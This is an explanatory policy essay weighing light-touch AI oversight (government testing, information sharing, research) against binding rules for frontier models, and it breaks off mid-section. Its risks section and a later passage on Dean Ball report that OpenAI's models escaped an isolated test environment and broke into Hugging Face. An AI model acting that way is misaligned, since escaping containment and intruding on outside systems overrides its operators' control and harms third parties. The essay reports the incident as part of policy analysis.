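# Can national-security risks from AI be managed through information sharing, oversight and research instead of sweeping regulation?

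## The risks, the instruments and the rules in dispute

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The models can write software and find flaws in it, answer advanced questions in chemistry and biology, and work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments began to address the dangers seriously in 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the subject. President Donald Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and what should replace it has been disputed since.

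One side favours a light-touch approach in which governments test models, exchange information with developers, use existing legal powers and fund security research, while developers take on no new general duties. The other side wants binding legal duties on frontier developers, enforced by penalties or the power to block a release. The US federal government has mostly taken the light-touch approach. *United States*, a late-2026 survey by the lawyer Tam, describes several bipartisan bills in Congress that would require audits, incident reporting or testing before release, none of which has become law. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws.

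### Four risks

AI-aided cyberattacks are the least hypothetical of the risks. Anthropic's Mythos model, released only on a restricted basis in April 2026, could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In late November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence of AI assistance in an attack that had forced services of the work and pensions ministry offline (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Investigators had not finished their work when he spoke (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

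The worry about chemical and biological weapons is that AI could give more people the know-how to make them. A model that can work out why a laboratory step failed might help someone with ill intent and little practical training get past the point where such people usually give up. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the danger in the same way. Lists of such risks usually include nuclear and radiological weapons too.

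Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. The public first saw a partial example in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. How far such behaviour could go is much less certain than the incident itself.

The last risk is theft. A trained model consists of its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, and anyone who copies them can run the model without being monitored by the company that built it. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warned in a blog post that the most advanced American models were vulnerable to theft by the Chinese state, which could quickly adapt them to its own ends. After the November 2026 elections, the podcast host Rob Wiblin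 went further in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, where he called it "entirely possible" that such theft was already happening, though he offered this as a suspicion. Theft matters to everything that follows because tests and safeguards that bind a developer don't bind someone who steals its model.

Lawmakers list much the same risks. All the American state bills that CSIS compared cover mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most add loss of control. They set the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The European Union also includes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which are serious but not usually what people have in mind when they argue about national security.

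### The agencies

Four government bodies do most of the work in this field.

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The administration has recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).
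- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American signals-intelligence service, part of the Defense Department, with deep expertise in breaking into and protecting computer systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of power grids, water systems and hospitals to defend theirs.
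- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government body that tests frontier models and researches safeguards; the AI Security Institute puts its own funding at £66 million a year.

### What the light-touch package contains

The first instrument is pre-deployment evaluation, in which a developer lets outside experts use a model before its release. The experts give it tasks that would matter to an attacker, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. CAISI has agreements for this with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CSET points to work by CAISI and the national laboratories with classified datasets, which let government testers check a model's chemical and biological knowledge against material that no company could lawfully hold. CAISI's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, limits the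 centre's focus to "demonstrable risks" and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Government agencies and AI companies can share information in both directions. Agencies can tell companies which foreign services are trying to break into their systems and how the government protects its own most sensitive sites. Companies can tell agencies what their newest models can do, who has tried to misuse them and what has gone wrong. Older industries often do this through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), where organisations in one sector exchange warnings about threats. CSET discusses an ISAC for AI, but acknowledges that agencies hold back intelligence that would expose a source, and that companies hesitate to reveal a capability to competitors or to report an embarrassing incident.

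Oversight under existing law means applying statutes that legislators wrote without frontier models in mind. Prosecutors can charge a person who uses AI to break into a computer under the same computer-crime law as any other intruder. Congress can hold hearings. A government can test AI systems before it buys them, and NIST lists an agreement between CAISI and the federal purchasing agency for that purpose. Existing powers can also be disruptive. After a June 2026 export-control directive against foreign access to Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. The episode prompted Rasser (2026) to call for an intermediate option in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

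Research is the slowest and least controversial part of the package. CSET proposes that the National Science Foundation fund better evaluation methods and that the defence and intelligence research agencies fund applied work, including ways to serve a model to millions of users without exposing its weights and ways to disrupt an AI agent that has gone rogue. Early access for defenders also belongs under research. It would give trusted partners, such as makers of widely used software or infrastructure operators, a powerful model so that they can repair their weaknesses before attackers obtain a similar one.

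### From voluntary commitments to licensing

"Regulation" covers measures that have little in common, but they can be ranked by how much of the decision they leave to the developer.

Voluntary commitments are the least binding instrument. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to assess and manage severe risks and to be open with governments about how they did it. In September 2026, American companies signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A company that breaks such a promise damages its reputation and perhaps loses some goodwill in Washington. The Associated Press found in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

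Mandatory disclosure is one step stricter. California's S.B. 53, in effect since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains which capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. Neither law gives the state power to approve the framework. Developers must also report serious incidents. In California they have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both laws apply only to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, from developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, so they cover very few companies.

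Mandatory testing without a veto goes further, because someone must examine the model or the developer's practices, not merely describe them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them but allows them to do so in-house. Illinois requires outside evaluators, though Tam describes the duty as an annual independent audit of compliance, starting in 2028, which is less than a fresh test of every model. Requiring outside evaluation is politically difficult. Legislators in both California and New York included it in draft laws and then removed it, in New York after fierce opposition.

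Mandatory testing with a veto lets the examiner hold up a release. The clearest current proposal is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would give the NSA a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model and could take 30 more. The developer could then generally release it only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

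That last provision separates the bill from licensing, the strictest option, under which nobody may build or release a model without government permission. Under the bill, a developer may release a model if the government does not respond. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, though the idea now sounds like a demand from the industry's fiercest critics.

Some bills combine several of these instruments. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have put duties on developers, operators of large computing clusters and auditors, and it included a "kill switch" provision for fully shutting down a dangerous model. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be as dangerous. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined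 contains a kill switch provision.

People who oppose "sweeping" regulation usually mean the top two rungs and broad packages like S.B. 1047. The formal federal position draws the line in the same place. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to models and disclaims any authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Many advocates of light measures would accept the second rung, and some would go higher. CSET says legislation may be necessary if companies do not voluntarily disclose enough. CNAS opposes "burdensome regulation" but wants officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary testing fails.

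What counts as sweeping regulation can shift, though. In December 2025 Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration's complaint about "onerous" state rules can extend even to disclosure requirements. Calling a scheme "voluntary" also doesn't settle how restrictive it is. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the administration's own framework a "de facto" licensing system, and the government had still not published the framework's text in mid-October.

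### The questions of fact

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much risk a country should accept for faster progress. But much of it is about questions that evidence can settle, or at least narrow.

1. *Does the government learn enough?* Everything in the light-touch package depends on companies telling officials what they know. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the definition of a covered model is too narrow. CNAS expects voluntary sharing to weaken as openness becomes more costly to the companies.

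2. *Do tests find the danger?* An evaluator may have too little time, or may be looking in the wrong place. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on the evaluation of agents, told the Associated Press that a check on whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made on the way. This question cuts against both sides, because a compulsory test is no sharper than a voluntary one and a veto is only as good as the finding behind it.

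3. *Does anyone act on a warning?* A test result changes nothing until a developer delays a release, repairs a safeguard or withdraws a model. CSET notes that companies may feel pressure to release a model that crosses their own risk threshold because a competitor will release a similar one anyway. The issue is whether existing law gives officials enough of a hold over a developer that would prefer to carry on.

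4. *Does defence keep pace?* The same model that finds a flaw for a defender will find it for an attacker, so a great deal depends on who gets it first and how fast the defender can install a repair. Burnham said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months together.

5. *What do binding rules cost, and what do they achieve?* Opponents predict slower innovation and paperwork that protects nobody, while supporters predict fewer disasters. Neither has much of a record to go on. The strictest American proposals never became law, California's disclosure duties are less than a year old, and the Illinois audits have yet to begin.

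## The case for testing, sharing and research without broad rules

People who favour the light-touch package make one of two claims. The strong thesis is that a country can manage the national-security risks of AI with the package alone, without ever putting new general duties on developers. The weak thesis is that the package should come first, with binding rules to follow if it fails. The two are easy to confuse because their supporters use much the same arguments. After a serious incident, however, supporters of the weak thesis can treat it as a reason to legislate, while supporters of the strong thesis will ask for better testing or more prosecutions.

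Two legal scholars, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), stated the weak thesis well in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, which they wrote in May, about three weeks before Trump signed the executive order. They argue that the country does not have to choose between two camps whose quarrel is out of date. One camp wanted the government or a third party to test models before release. The other, which included the Trump administration, thought such testing would slow American companies down. In their view, the country gains from powerful models only when the armed forces and private companies use them, and cautious users will wait until they trust a model to be reliable and controllable. A company also cannot release a model that helps with cyberattacks or pathogens until its safeguards work. Trust and safeguards both depend on knowing how models behave and why, which researchers still understand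 poorly. Companies do some of this research, but they have more profitable uses for their chips. Frazier and Rozenshtein therefore want the government to pay for more of it, and they expect the country that understands its models best to be best placed to use them at scale.

Frazier and Rozenshtein ask Congress to make the National AI Research Resource, which lends computing power and data to academics, permanent in law, to bring more AI experts into government and to give NIST more money. They also want the president to rebuild CISA, which had lost about a third of its staff to budget cuts, and to use two sections of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence. None of these steps puts a general duty on developers, but Frazier and Rozenshtein describe them as a start that can "help inform future laws, regulations, and policies", which is the weak thesis. Their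 case also relies on the hope that understanding of AI will come before the models it is needed for, because otherwise it won't help a country lead.

### Nobody yet knows what to regulate

Dean Ball expects AI to change society profoundly, but he thinks most proposals for governing it are premature. He spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the administration's AI Action Plan. In 2025, after leaving, he told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that early rules tend to stick, so lawmakers who guess wrong about what form the technology will take may lock a country into the outcome they wanted to avoid.

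One of Ball's examples is how models learn. The models of the time learned during training and then stayed largely fixed. Developers might get a model to pick up new skills on the job by giving it an enormous working memory, which would hardly change how it should be governed. Or they might let it alter its own weights as it works, which Ball thinks would pose an entirely different set of risks. A test done before release would then no longer describe the model a month later. Ball doesn't want the law to assume either path. He also worries about the computing thresholds in the Californian and New York laws, which he expects to "age really poorly".

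Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, starts from a more general principle he calls "permissionless innovation". He thinks society does best when inventors don't need anyone's approval before they build. In R Street's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, he contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach to policy. R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes his position as allowing experiments unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted law to deal with particular abuses.

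The argument against waiting until a model is known to be safe is that nobody can find that out in a laboratory. Mittelsteadt (2024), in *Shaping the AI Revolution*, a policy brief on which Ball collaborated, argues that people discover a technology's limits and dangers by using it widely, so a rule that developers must certify a model free of risk before deployment would demand the impossible. Mittelsteadt prefers to regulate conduct, because ideas of what counts as fraud or theft change far more slowly than software does. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) adds that AI is a system of many layers, and that people who treat it as a single object can use any risk in it to justify oversight of the whole. Townhall's *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* (2026) quotes the most extreme version of the argument, from Mani Basharzad, a researcher at the Institute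 of Economic Affairs, who concludes that "we should do nothing about AI" while the data accumulate.

All of this assumes that a warning will come before any irreversible harm and that legislators will then act quickly. Legislators have a poor record of doing so. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) points out that doctors had identified black lung, the coal miners' disease, by the mid-19th century, but the federal government did not begin to regulate the dust that causes it until 1969. Wiblin put much the same objection to Ball, that a government which waits until the last moment may act too late.

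Ball thinks a democratic government should usually react to events, but he makes an exception for well-defined threats. Quantum computers will be able to break today's encryption, so he approves of the American government's decision to set standards for replacements now. He considers biosecurity and cybersecurity somewhat similar, though more diffuse. Those are two of the main risks at issue here, so his argument from ignorance is weakest on national security. It is stronger for loss of control, which he thought unlikely. But he spoke before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Although that was a far smaller event than the rebellion he had in mind, it makes Thierer's exception for concrete, near-term threats harder to set aside.

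### Companies may tell a partner more

The companies that build frontier models hold most of the knowledge about them. A company may use its most capable model internally for months before announcing it, and officials can't test or prepare for a model they haven't heard of. On this view, the federal government's first task is to find out what exists, and it will learn more if the companies regard it as a partner.

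The essay in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, builds its policy around this point. Written while Biden was president, it argues that the government should be able to see how AI systems are progressing. Intelligence and defence agencies would do this partly by buying and using the systems, and companies would brief officials under the Defense Production Act. Frazier and Rozenshtein propose making such briefings routine through a quarterly survey under section 705 of the act. The survey would cover what each developer's best models can do, including models deployed only internally, and the answers could stay confidential.

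Antitrust law also gives companies reason to be careful about what they tell each other. They already exchange safety practices through a nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum, and the law lets them compare ways of testing a model. But if they agreed on which models to release and when, a court might treat them as a cartel. Under Section 708, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement for national defence, and companies that take part gain a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first confirm, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, that no option less harmful to competition would work. Frazier and Rozenshtein would use such an agreement to let companies promise one another not to deploy models with certain capabilities until society is ready for them. A company that held back alone would lose customers to a rival. If it worked, such an agreement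 could restrain developers more than California's disclosure law does, without imposing a duty on anyone.

This argument assumes that companies will be more candid without broad rules. A company's lawyers know that a regulator can penalise it for an awkward disclosure, so they will advise it to say as little as the law allows. That is plausible, but Ball's own favourite comparison, with bank supervision, is evidence against it. American bank examiners can send a bank a private notice, called a "matter requiring attention", about a practice that breaks no rule but could get out of hand, and then return some months later to see what the bank has done. This exchange takes place, largely in secret, even though banks are heavily regulated. Confidentiality may therefore do more to encourage candour than the absence of legal force.

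Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, starts from the same shortage of information and reaches the opposite conclusion. Its *Request for Information* (2025) opposes broad restrictions on open-weight models and warns against stifling innovation, but it recommends transparency requirements for developers and a policy that "mandates or incentivizes" incident reporting, both of which it describes as inexpensive.

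### Expertise that only the state has

Some tests of a model's risks draw on secret information that governments have and companies mostly lack. To judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen is dangerous, an evaluator has to know which steps in making a weapon are difficult and which of them a hostile group has already mastered. Knowing how well the best intelligence services can hack also helps an evaluator judge a model's hacking skill.

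In *AI raises the stakes for national security* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues that states acting alone can often do little more than hold a company liable after harm has occurred. Preventing the gravest harms, he writes, takes technical expertise and classified systems that only the federal government has. CAISI already lets companies draw on both before they widely deploy a model.

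Supporters of this approach could also make more of the fact that statutes have to be public. If legislators wrote down exactly which biological or cyber capabilities make a model dangerous, they would give attackers a list of what to seek. A cleared official who tests a model and speaks to its developer in private avoids that problem, and Executive Order 14409 keeps the threshold for a covered frontier model classified.

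But the need for secret expertise doesn't settle whether government review should be voluntary. Gottheimer, the sponsor of the bill that would give the NSA a say over releases, cites that need to argue that review should be compulsory. He said in November that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review (MeriTalk).

The case for a light-touch approach depends on the state lending its expertise without also gaining control. In International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout welcomed the June order's voluntary design but warned that classified benchmarks and federal determinations could become gatekeeping. Events soon gave his warning some support. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, recounts Anthropic's claim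 that officials had helped test its Fable model and assured the company that it was safe. The government then imposed export controls anyway, based on verbal evidence and with no report of an expert evaluation. Ball complained that month, in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that nobody knew what a company had to do to satisfy the administration, and that the administration didn't seem to know either. Keeping a threshold secret prevents attackers from learning it, but also gives a developer little basis for an appeal.

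### Laws already on the books

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, was asked in September 2026 what penalties AI-aided hacking deserves. He said that much of the legal framework was already there: "I'm not even sure that we need to reinvent the wheel". He wanted the authorities to enforce the law on cyberattacks and adapt it where necessary, according to Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026). Delangue has an interest in the matter, because his company hosts open-weight models, which new rules might affect heavily. But the company was also a victim of such an attack, and victims of a crime don't usually argue that the law is adequate.

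The administration takes a similar approach. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing existing criminal statutes against people who use AI to break into or damage computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Governments can also use export law to control chips, and perhaps models, and can refuse to buy from careless suppliers. Sometimes officials need only announce that an old statute covers a new case. Mittelsteadt cites the Federal Communications Commission's ruling that a law on automated telephone calls applies to AI-generated voices.

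The claim that existing law is enough is partly a guess, because nobody has mapped the government's existing powers over AI. Mittelsteadt notes that a 2020 executive order told agencies to work out which of their powers applied to AI, but only 12 percent complied. He blames bad timing, since Trump signed the order just before a change of administration. He wants a map that would show Congress where existing powers overlap and where they leave gaps.

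The whole argument rests on the belief that someone will be within the law's reach and that punishment afterwards will be enough. That belief is reasonable for fraud, where the criminal wants to stay alive and keep the money, but not for a mass killing. On Wiblin's podcast, Ball mocked the idea of holding a terrorist liable for a pandemic by saying he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda. He concluded that AI companies have some responsibility to guard against well-known harms. A different difficulty arises when a model attacks without instructions, because the developer can deny intending the crime. The law professor Zephyr Teachout complained, in remarks quoted in the Los Angeles Times, that many people treat such denials from OpenAI as if they settled the matter.

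Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) also object in principle to stretching old laws. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, they compare it to the hasty patches programmers accept to meet a deadline, which work for the moment but make the next change harder. They cite the export controls used against Anthropic, which officials lifted after informal negotiations, as less transparent and stable than a statute would have been.

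### What broad rules would cost

Opponents of broad rules think they would do three kinds of harm, the simplest of which is delay. A developer spends an enormous sum on training a model and recovers much of it in the first few months, before competitors catch up and prices fall. Each week spent waiting for approval shortens that period. Ball made this argument in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, and added that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell to the whole world. If they can't, China or anyone else with a comparable model gains.

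Rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain, because a large developer can afford a compliance department and a start-up may not be able to. Will Thibeau, a former Palantir executive, suspects that this is why Anthropic and OpenAI support regulation, which he says would entrench a "duopoly" (Townhall's *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction* (2026)). Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues more cautiously that restricted releases may concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while drawing money and attention away from securing the weak computer systems that make AI-aided attacks so dangerous.

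Ball worries most that interest groups will redirect a regulator after its founders have moved on. The original plan for California's S.B. 1047 included a body to oversee frontier developers. Even if that body had been created to prevent pandemics, he expects that teachers, actors and therapists whose jobs AI threatens would soon have noticed its power over AI companies and pressed it to use that power for them. He reads laws in Nevada and Illinois against mental health care by chatbot as the work of such groups. He accepts that a society might decide to protect these jobs, but he doesn't want it to use an office meant to prevent catastrophes, partly because the office would then do its original job badly.

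These costs are real only if the rules are broad. California's disclosure law requires only the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Smaller ones must still publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but no developer needs the state's approval before a release. The argument is much stronger against licensing. It also assumes that a country without broad rules will have a free market, but the American government withdrew two models worldwide without passing any law. Even if the costs are as large as critics of regulation fear, someone must still decide how much danger to accept to avoid them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was unusually direct about this in October 2026, when he called for lighter regulation, arguing that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits.

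### Enough, or only a start

Thierer comes closest to firmly holding the strong thesis. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe his programme as enforcing existing laws and using "soft law", meaning guidance and standards that no court enforces. Delangue leans the same way on cyberattacks, though he hedges. Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). He also withdrew a more ambitious draft of the June order because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership (Hoover Institution). Even so, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the section of the order that disclaims compulsory licensing also lays the groundwork for a mandatory scheme.

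The weak thesis has more defenders among people who have worked out a detailed policy. Frazier and Rozenshtein hold it, as does CNAS, which keeps a plan for compulsory testing in reserve. Mittelsteadt would have agencies report gaps in existing statutes to Congress, which could then fill them. Ball also holds the weak thesis. "You can do small things now," he told Wiblin, "but you can't take big ambitious steps yet." He opposed S.B. 1047, then supported S.B. 53 after the release of OpenAI's o1-preview convinced him that dangerous capabilities were nearer than he had thought. He has since proposed that government-certified auditors check each developer (SmarterX). Lehane shares the light-touch side's faith in CAISI, but he wants a single national standard and compares it to car safety rules, which are compulsory.

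Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, has publicly moved from defending voluntary measures towards supporting legislation. In May 2026 he argued that NIST's voluntary guidelines and CAISI's testing agreements already gave the government what it needed (Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026)). By July he called the voluntary scheme "a licensing system in disguise", in some ways worse than open licensing, and asked Congress for a regime with clear limits that would apply only to significant risks. In October, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, he wrote that a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it overrode state laws. He came to see a statute as protection for developers because he was alarmed by officials using old powers without a written standard, not because he had become more afraid of AI.

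The City Journal essay fits neither thesis neatly. It says that the government "should focus primarily on understanding AI, not regulating it", but it also proposes a good deal of regulation. Companies would have to train their systems in the United States. The government would impose strict cybersecurity standards on the laboratories that build the most powerful models and help them check that their employees have no ties to foreign governments. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau would gain new powers, including the power to block the export of model weights. These measures are meant to prevent theft. The essay uses a RAND Corporation scale on which a laboratory needs level 3 security to keep out ordinary cybercriminals, level 4 to keep out North Korea and level 5 to keep out China. Google DeepMind had graded itself below level 3. The security standards would be binding rules,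 even if developers remained free to release whatever they liked.

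## The case that catastrophic risk needs binding rules

Supporters of binding rules also want most of the light-touch measures, but they object that developers can decline any of them and will be more tempted to as models become more valuable. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an early version of this argument. Its 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper described three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release, when users find better ways to prompt a model or connect it to other tools. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a widely available model. Dangerous capabilities also spread quickly, because rivals reproduce them, thieves steal the models or developers publish the weights. The paper called self-regulation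 an important first step but unlikely to be enough, and recommended safety standards, better information for regulators and a means of enforcement.

A conscientious company might deal with these problems without being required to. The case for binding rules therefore depends on the reasons a company would take less care than the public needs.

### Who pays for a catastrophe

When a company considers a safety measure, it weighs the cost against the harm it would suffer itself. If its model helped someone start a pandemic, the company could lose everything it owns, and the victims would bear the rest of the harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School compares letting victims sue after an accident with setting safety standards in advance. Which works better depends on four factors. Shavell was not writing about AI, but all four apply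 to frontier developers.

1. *Knowledge about the risk.* Liability leaves decisions about safety to the company, which is an advantage if the company understands the risk better than officials do. A frontier developer knows far more than any official about its model and customers, although the state knows more about weapons and foreign spies. On balance this favours liability.
2. *Ability to pay.* The threat of damages stops working once they exceed what a company owns. A pandemic could easily cost more than any developer is worth, which favours regulation.
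3. *The chance of escaping a lawsuit.* Victims must find out who harmed them and prove it. That would be difficult after an attack planned with a stolen or open-weight model, because the developer would have no record of the attacker's use. This favours regulation too.
4. *Administrative costs.* Courts examine a company's conduct only after harm, while inspectors have to examine it all the time. Shavell, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, later showed that this makes liability inherently cheaper to enforce. The saving is modest when there are only a handful of companies to inspect.

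Shavell concluded that liability is suitable for ordinary accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. By the same reasoning, courts could handle a chatbot's bad financial advice, and only catastrophic risks would need binding rules.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) expresses the argument mathematically. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would cause harm *h*. The public is best off if the company minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a company that faces only the threat of lawsuits minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is everything the company owns. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the company owns $1 trillion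 and there is a 50% chance that victims sue. If the catastrophe happened, the company would expect to pay $500 billion, a twentieth of the harm. It would therefore spend a dollar on safety only if that dollar prevented at least $20 of expected harm.

In the model, regulation works better than liability when *q* or *y* is low enough, and using both is usually better than using either alone. But if *q* or *y* is very low, liability adds nothing, because no company will do more than the regulator demands.

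Defenders of the light-touch package can reply that companies fear losing customers as well as being sued. As Frazier and Rozenshtein argue, cautious customers avoid models they don't trust. Defenders could also cite a version of Shavell's model in which the regulator knows something about the danger that companies don't, as governments do about weapons. Companies that underestimate the danger take too little care, but officials could correct this by telling them what they know. Information sharing is a good remedy for ignorance, but it does much less to change companies' incentives, since a fully informed company still counts only the share of the harm that it expects to pay for.

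The model is a weaker guide to how well real regulators would do. It assumes that the regulator knows enough to set the right standard for the average company, and Ball objects that nobody yet knows enough to do this for frontier models. Shavell gives a good reason to expect developers to take too little care, but an ill-informed agency could still require the wrong precautions.

### Competition punishes the careful

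Two developers might be about to release similar models that each give hackers too much help, and fixing either model would take three months. If only one developer fixes its model, it loses three months of sales and the public gains almost nothing, because hackers will use the other model. Each company might be happy to wait if the other did, and a binding rule would require both to wait.

There is some evidence that AI companies don't reliably keep their safety promises. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have retreated from such promises, or found ways around them, within two years. Competition may not be the only reason, since a company can also revise a promise after learning that it was a poor one.

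Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Anthropic carried out one part of his plan alone by offering outside evaluators desks, badges and company laptops. The other parts required coordination with rivals and governments. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised to let evaluators in too, so companies sometimes match a rival's precautions without a law. But waiting alone for the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain would cost a company far more than hosting evaluators.

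The light-touch answer is to let companies agree to delay releases. Representative Latta of Ohio proposed an amendment that would exempt companies from antitrust law when they coordinate solely to reduce AI security risks, even by delaying a release. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks's bill would let developers share information about threats and coordinate their responses. The attorney general could seek an injunction against anyone who abused the exemption, according to Representative Whitesides's office. Like the agreements that Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest, these measures would remove a legal obstacle to caution. But they wouldn't require the most impatient company to join, and if it stayed out, the others would have to decide whether to keep waiting while it took their customers.

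Binding rules have a similar weakness abroad, because an American statute can't make a Chinese developer wait. Partly for that reason, Amodei's plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments.

### The company that declines

Officials running a voluntary scheme can't examine a model if its developer declines to take part, and developers with something to hide have the most reason to decline. When Trump signed the June order, Gottheimer called it a step in the right direction but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that AI companies can walk away whenever they like. He compares AI with medicines, nuclear technology and cars, all of which he says the country vets before they reach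 the public. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, however, which weakens the comparison with cars.

Defenders of voluntary testing can point out that the leading American developers already take part. There are so few of them that everyone would notice if one left, and the government could stop buying from it. Sexton himself calls most of the companies responsible and cooperative, but he worries about what happens when one of them changes its mind. If a model is sufficiently dangerous, a single refusal to have it tested could lead to a catastrophe.

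Binding rules would also fail to reach some people. Anderljung and his co-authors collected examples of how quickly capabilities spread. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMa model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Within seven months of OpenAI announcing GPT-3, Google DeepMind appears to have developed a model that outperformed it. If the pattern holds, a rule that stops one developer from releasing a dangerous capability gains time until someone beyond the rule's reach has it too, and that time is valuable only if people use it to prepare.

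ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, proposes controls on computing power in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It would require a licence for any training run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations and for any data centre capable of more than 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. A data centre at that limit would have to run at full capacity for more than three years to complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The plan would therefore leave little room for evasion, but it would also cover many facilities that could not practically train a frontier model.

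### Harm that nobody can undo

Courts and regulators usually impose fines and damages after harm occurs. That is acceptable when money can repair the harm, but not when people have died, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

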